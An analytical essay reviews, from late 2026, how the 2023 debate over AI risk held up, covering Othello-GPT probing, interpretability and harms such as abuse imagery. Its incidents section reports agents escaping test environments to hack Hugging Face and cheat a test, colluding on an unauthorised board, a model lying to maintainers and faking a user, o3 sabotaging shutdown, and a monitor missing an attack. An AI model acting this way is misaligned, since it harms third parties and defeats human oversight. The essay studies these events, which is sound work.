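After training, the move that Othello-GPT, a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

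Li and colleagues then tested whether the model represented the board internally. Each of its eight layers turns the list of moves into 512 numbers. They trained small separate programs, called probes, to work out from those numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about only 1.7% of the squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about roughly 26% on an untrained model, so Othello-GPT must have picked up a lot of information about the board during training.

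A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, so the team also edited the numbers until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, then let the model continue. If Othello-GPT was using the board, it should now predict moves that were legal on the altered board. In 1,000 tests its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the predictions it made before the edit. The average was 0.06 on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, so the model can't have been recalling similar games.

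Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, writes that the probes didn't impress her at first, because they were powerful enough that they could have computed the board themselves from a compressed record of the moves. Linear probes, which only add up weighted numbers, are too simple to do that, and in the original study they misclassified more than 20% of the squares.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that Othello-GPT, a language model trained on Othello moves, records each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent rather than as black or white. Linear probes trained to detect this classified up to 99.6% of the squares correctly. They could also flip a disc in the model's internal board by adding a vector to its activations, and its moves changed to match. Mitchell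 and some colleagues tried to disprove these results and failed. In 2025, other researchers trained seven more language models on Othello and found similar internal boards in all of them.

Othello-GPT is strong evidence that a program can learn more than surface statistics from predicting sequences. It also fits Bender and colleagues' definition of a language model as a system trained to predict strings, so they were too sweeping in denying that such a system could have any model of the world.

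But Othello is a special case, because the list of moves determines the position completely. People write about only a small part of the world, and a lot of what they write is false. The experiment therefore can't show that a chatbot has an accurate model of anything as complicated as a city or a war. Othello-GPT also never connected "E3" with a real board or a player's intentions, so it learned no meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

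### Rules of thumb

Later work showed that Othello-GPT's internal board is messier than it first seemed. Nanda and colleagues noticed that from about the middle of a game, the model often found the legal moves in a layer before the one where the complete board appeared. It apparently had shortcuts for nearly full boards. Editing the internal board still changed the model's moves, so it probably used both the board and the shortcuts.

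In 2024, students in Nanda's training programme reported that the model computes the state of the board from many small rules. Under one rule that Mitchell describes, if somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Some rules are wrong in some positions, and some contradict each other, but added together they nearly always give the right board. Mitchell thinks that such a "bag of heuristics" would not carry over to a ten-by-ten board, and she concludes that there is still no strong evidence of abstract world models in large language models. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers looking for a whole world model have found only fragments.

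Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new task. They trained one on simulated orbits until it could predict planets' next positions, even in solar systems it had not seen. Then they gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the rest. A model that had learned Newton's law would have done this easily, but this one's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of data.

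They also tested Othello models by assigning each board position a random label and training the models on a few examples. Different lists of moves can lead to the same position, so a model that relied on the board would give those lists the same label. The models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next. The models had learned what mattered for the original task and made little use of the board when the task changed.

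Vafa described a similar problem with a model of Manhattan's streets in Harvard University's *Does AI understand?* (2025). He said it was in effect "reconstructing the map every time you take a turn". In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Gary Marcus blames this kind of failure on trying to do without the explicit world models that ordinary software has.

The results on orbits are a good reason to doubt Hinton's claim that accurate prediction requires understanding, at least if understanding means finding the underlying law. But they don't show that the model is only a parrot. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' orbits in the seventeenth century without knowing Newton's law, and he understood a good deal about them.

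The evidence from chatbots is also mixed. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated its representation of Texas and then answered "Austin". When they replaced Texas with California inside the model, it answered "Sacramento". When writing a couplet, the model chose the rhyme for the second line before starting that line.

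To add 36 and 59, Claude estimated the size of the answer and separately worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to. So the model did some real multi-step reasoning, used some odd shortcuts and gave a false account of its method. The researchers' technique produced a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

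Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that it had proven difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. His team is having more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Language models can contain internal models of what their text describes, but it is still unclear how accurate or complete those are in the largest systems.

### What the models can do

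The question about performance has a much clearer answer than it did in 2023. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A day later there was a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles two other central problems in the same area of mathematics.

This is hard to reconcile with the octopus story, in which O succeeds only because A reads sense into its replies. Lean, by contrast, accepts a proof only if every step follows.

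The models probably recombined steps they had seen in other proofs, as human mathematicians do. But if "recombining text" can include proving something that experts had been trying to prove for 35 years, critics can no longer use the phrase to explain what a machine can't do.

The same company's leading model still fails in a way that is consistent with the view that it is a stochastic parrot. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that of the factual questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% instead of declining to answer. The figure excludes the questions it answered correctly, so it doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers were false.

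In October the firm had measured a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If models guessed only because they predict text, the rates would probably be much closer. The difference suggests that a lot depends on how a company trains its model, so a company whose model guesses often can't blame only the technology.

### Danger without meaning

Neither the proof nor the Othello experiments can show whether models grasp meaning in Bender's sense. She and Koller defined meaning in terms of what speakers intend, and allowed that a system might perform very well without grasping it. Training on images and on the results of running code may have given newer models some of the connection to the world that Bender and Koller said was missing. How much of that connection a model needs in order to grasp meaning is partly a matter of definition.

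The danger doesn't depend on whether language models are only stochastic parrots. A chess program has no communicative intent and still beats every human player. Hinton's argument that control helps with almost any goal, which he repeated in Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built* (2023), applies to any system that plans well enough, whether or not it understands its words. Models have already broken into real companies' systems during tests, and the companies would have been no safer if the models had only been manipulating symbols. Bender has to accept part of this reasoning, since all the harms she warned of in 2021 come from machines that she thinks understand nothing.

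Internal models matter more, because a system that relies only on heuristics may fail when a plan takes it far from its training data, as taking over the world certainly would. The results on orbits and street maps are therefore somewhat reassuring, but less so as models solve more problems that nobody had solved before.

Bender still rejects the idea that these systems think. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, she and Hanna call them "synthetic text extruding machines", a phrase that *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists* quotes. In her 2023 talk, she would not call them AI. She thought synthetic text might be suitable where only the form of the language matters or where people can check the content thoroughly, but only if the developers had not exploited workers or taken data without permission. One possible use was practising a foreign language.

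She did not consider search a suitable use. She argued that a system that answers questions is arguably more dangerous when it is right 95% of the time than when it is right 70% of the time, presumably because people stop checking. This is a better argument than the parrot comparison, and it doesn't depend on models being stupid, since people will believe their guesses more readily as they get better at mathematics.

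## What later events showed about the dangers each side stressed

By the end of 2026, people could check some of what both sides had said in 2023. Those who warned of extinction had made forecasts, while their critics had mostly described damage that companies were already doing. A fair test of the critics' claims is therefore whether that damage grew.

### How soon AI would rival people

In March 2023 Hinton told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less. That summer Bengio thought superhuman AI was probably 5 to 20 years away. The pause letter was bolder, stating in March that AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

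The letter was premature. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, later found that GPT-4 could reliably complete only software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), looking back at the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a piece of the same name, recall that by 2025 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) could automate hours of a programmer's work. In 2026 models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

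Neither man's forecast has reached its deadline, since Bengio's range begins in 2028 and Hinton's ends in 2043. But progress has been faster than Hinton expected. In November 2026 he said superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*).

The pace may also be increasing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

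### Models that left their test environments

The pause letter also warned of digital minds that not even their creators could reliably control. In May 2023 Hinton said an AI with a goal would set itself subgoals nobody had asked for. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute disagreed that month, saying AI systems "do what they are programmed to do".

At the end of 2025 there was still little evidence of models misbehaving outside experiments that researchers had built to tempt them into it. That October, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible". A month later, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned", though he remained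 very worried about future ones.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the company Margaret Mitchell had joined after Google fired her. According to The Decoder, they did this to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Investigators first thought that one or two agents were involved, but METR later counted roughly 700 that had attacked the company directly over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

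On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another case. Its testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, access to the internet. In Paul Christiano's account, which Field reports, the model posted malicious code in a public software project, then encountered its maintainers, lied to them and invented another user to vouch for the code. Hinton had said in 2023 that a machine without hands could still "get us to pull levers", and the model's deception of the maintainers was an attempt to do that.

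Anthropic examined four other incidents in September 2026. In each, the company had given a Claude model a hacking exercise and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had left the environment connected to the internet, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

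One objection is that the program was told to hack a computer and did so, which makes the mistake human. Anthropic at first took roughly this view. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that critics complained the company had told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later backed away from that letter. In 2023 ethics researchers had feared that companies would blame the machine to escape blame themselves, but Anthropic instead blamed a faulty setup.

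Anthropic changed its mind after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when Anthropic gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted. A third model stopped after identifying its mistake, but carried on in most reruns. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

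These cases refute Aitken's remark. They also support part of the argument for extinction risk, because the models treated other people's computers as means to a goal and people as obstacles. But Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that a model had tried to hide evidence, work with other agents or pursue anything beyond the exercise. The OpenAI agents did work together, but they were trying to cheat on a test. Nobody has shown that a model sought power for its own purposes.

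The incidents also fit the argument Gebru and her co-authors made in March 2023 that harm comes from what companies do when they deploy automated systems. Anthropic ran powerful models without their usual safeguards in an environment built by a contractor, and failed to check whether that environment was connected to the internet. Better security would have prevented its four break-ins, but it might not help as much with the models' conduct. In a simulated repeat of the worst incident, two newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

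### METR's review and Christiano's forecast

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low ten months earlier. One of its main claims was that the company's models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly.

METR's reviewers agreed in October that the risk was probably low. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's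 internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but requested no redactions.

METR's reason for calling the risk low isn't very reassuring, though the rating itself seems to support the critics. If models are safe mostly because they are weak, they become less safe as they improve. Two weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

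Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, is much more worried. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, an estimate not limited to the next few years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that if development continued as fast as possible, a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip". He meant that AI systems would be running things and nobody, including the American president, could stop them. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, which is a weaker claim than extinction.

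He puts the chance of an AI takeover within a year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He separately gives a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If only such a system could take over, the two figures imply that he sees about a 30% chance that the system, once built, would do so.

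Christiano had just joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. He also wanted the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, which suggests he was not trying to promote OpenAI.

Neither his forecast nor METR's judgement comes from a reliable measurement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. The incidents are good evidence that models can act against their makers' intentions, but nobody knows how to turn them into a probability of takeover.

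### The pause that did not happen

The letter's signatories had wanted a shared halt, but no laboratory stopped training for six months in 2023. More than three years later, some companies individually slowed down a little. OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks.

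It is hard to say whether the pause was needed, because the letter did not specify what would happen without one. The 2026 incidents support its warning that companies were building systems they couldn't reliably control. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe, and it now supports a coordinated slowdown. But a six-month halt in 2023 would probably have done little to prevent the incidents, which involved agents trained much later.

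Humanity's survival so far is very weak evidence about whether the extinction warnings were right. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) quotes Hinton as putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10%. If that risk were spread evenly, humanity would have about a 98% chance of surviving the first three and a half years. Suppose someone in 2023 thought Hinton's figure and a risk of zero were equally plausible. After three and a half years without a catastrophe, their confidence in Hinton's figure should fall from 50% to about 49.5%. If the risk comes mostly in later years, as many safety researchers expect, it should fall even less.

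Christiano's forecast is easier to test. If development continues at full speed and no takeover has happened by November 2029, someone who started with the same even split should lower their confidence in his 50 percent estimate to about a third.

### The ghost story and the plug

Meredith Whittaker called the danger a "ghost story" in 2023. This was too strong if she meant any escape of AI systems from their makers' control, since limited versions of that have now happened at leading laboratories. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against their developers' intentions. Her description still fits extinction in one respect, because nobody has observed anything close to it.

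She also said that people could always unplug the servers, and as far as anyone knows, that was still true in 2026. In tests published in 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. But no model is known to have prevented its own shutdown outside an experiment.

But people have to notice a problem before they can unplug an AI system. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August. It later searched about 481 million records of its models' work. When Anthropic tested new software for monitoring its models' reasoning, the software failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the systems under attack as simulated, based on the model's written reasoning.

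Whittaker's argument therefore works well for a single misbehaving program on a known machine, but less well for hundreds of agents whose owner doesn't know what they are doing.

### The harms that critics listed

Hanna and Bender put fake pornography near the top of their list in August 2023, and that problem has grown. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online, identified more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* reports that 98% of the images for which the IWF recorded age and sex showed girls.

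Three organisations have counted some of the harms that critics named, or something close to them:

| What they counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-generated images of child sexual abuse identified by the IWF | 4,512 in all of 2025 | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 |
| News sites written mostly by AI, found by the rating company NewsGuard | 49 in May 2023 | 1,271 in May 2025 |
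| Electricity used by data centres worldwide, from the International Energy Agency | About 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 | About 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 |

The first two counts also depend on how hard people looked. Even so, the increases are large, and the monthly rate in the first count almost tripled.

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, including "nudification" apps that make a person in a photograph appear naked. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading.

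On the day the EU's ban on AI "nudification" began, nine of the ten leading sites were still online there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge the law, but the visits show how widely the sites were used before it took effect.

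The claim that companies were taking creative work without permission also held up. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement got final approval in July 2026. But the settlement concerned how the company had obtained the books and didn't establish that training on them was illegal. In June 2025 two California judges found that training was fair use in the cases before them, though one said such copying would often be illegal, according to The Rio Times. The artists' broader complaint, that companies profit from their work without asking, remains unresolved.

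Harm to data workers and bias in AI systems have persisted, but the evidence doesn't show whether either has grown. In 2025 the labour rights group Equidem collected accounts from data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, many of whom described depression, insomnia or other psychological harm. Their accounts resemble the 2023 complaints about harm to workers who filtered content for ChatGPT. Such accounts are good evidence of how the work affects people, but not of how many it affects.

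The same year, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them about 90% of the time. This suggests that employers can't rely on a human making the final decision to correct a biased system. The experiment did not measure bias in the products that employers actually use.

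The amendment that added the nudification ban to the EU's AI Act also postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

Critics were only partly right about polluted information. Gebru and her co-authors warned in March 2023 that synthetic media was spreading rapidly, and they were right. But Narayanan and Kapoor argued that month that distributing false stories was harder than writing them, and NewsGuard's count doesn't show how many people read the sites. When the two researchers later examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections, they found that about half weren't meant to deceive anyone and concluded that AI had not changed political misinformation much. They were checking something close to their own prediction, but the flood of propaganda was at least much less dramatic than the pause letter's signatories had feared.

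The growth in energy use is clearer. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity by 2030 under governments' stated policies, roughly double the 2025 figure. It attributed about three-quarters of the increase to AI. The projection could be too high because not all the planned data centres will be built, partly because electricity grids can't supply them. Bender and colleagues were right about the direction in 2021, though one emissions estimate they cited was far too large.

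### Claims that failed or were too vague to check

Some of the sceptics' claims about AI itself have held up worst. In June 2023, Melanie Mitchell thought that AI would not become autonomous enough to be dangerous in the near future. She gave no date, but three years is a reasonable reading of "near future", and by then AI agents were attacking companies without being told to. LeCun predicted that better designs would replace language models within five years, by mid-2028, which looks unlikely.

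Lazar, Howard and Narayanan did better with their claim that people misusing AI were the nearer danger. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations that September. The earliest of the company's own break-ins dates from January 2026. So for serious hacking, misuse came first, but only by about four months.

The warnings are harder to disprove, partly because they were so loosely worded. The extinction statement contains no date or probability, so nothing that has happened since could contradict it. Hinton said in May 2023 that models were "very close" to human intelligence, without specifying in what way. Yudkowsky predicted that same spring that everyone would probably die if somebody built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions. That prediction can't be tested until somebody builds one, when it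 would be too late to act on the result.

Critics also made vague claims. "Concentration of power" could mean market share, political influence or control of computing equipment, and one can change without the others. Anyone checking in 2026 whether the DAIR statement was right about it would first have to choose a measure.

### How the main figures' views moved

Bender and Hanna changed their views very little. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that people who promise an AI paradise and people who fear an AI apocalypse both mistakenly believe that machines are about to become all-powerful. The book came out a year before the incidents of 2026, so it could not have addressed them. Gebru was still calling claims of existential risk overblown in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. She could fairly cite that attack as another case of a company's failures harming other people.

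Hinton's estimates of existential risk have varied more than his overall warning. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying in April 2024 that he thought the risk was "more than 50%". He said then that he usually gave a lower figure because other experts disagreed with him. He did change his mind about stopping AI development. In 2023 he had called a pause "utterly unrealistic", but in October 2025 he and Bengio signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public supported it.

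Bengio has put more of his effort into a technical solution. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build an AI that explains and predicts without having goals of its own. If this works, the AI would avoid the step in the extinction-risk argument where a machine seeks control to achieve a goal. The leading companies have meanwhile built agents, which pursue goals.

In March 2025 Whittaker also warned about AI agents. She said an assistant that could book a concert and tell your friends about it would need access to your browser, credit card, calendar and messages. She was worried about privacy and security, not about machines taking over, but her advice to be careful about what these systems can access would have been useful to the laboratories a year later.
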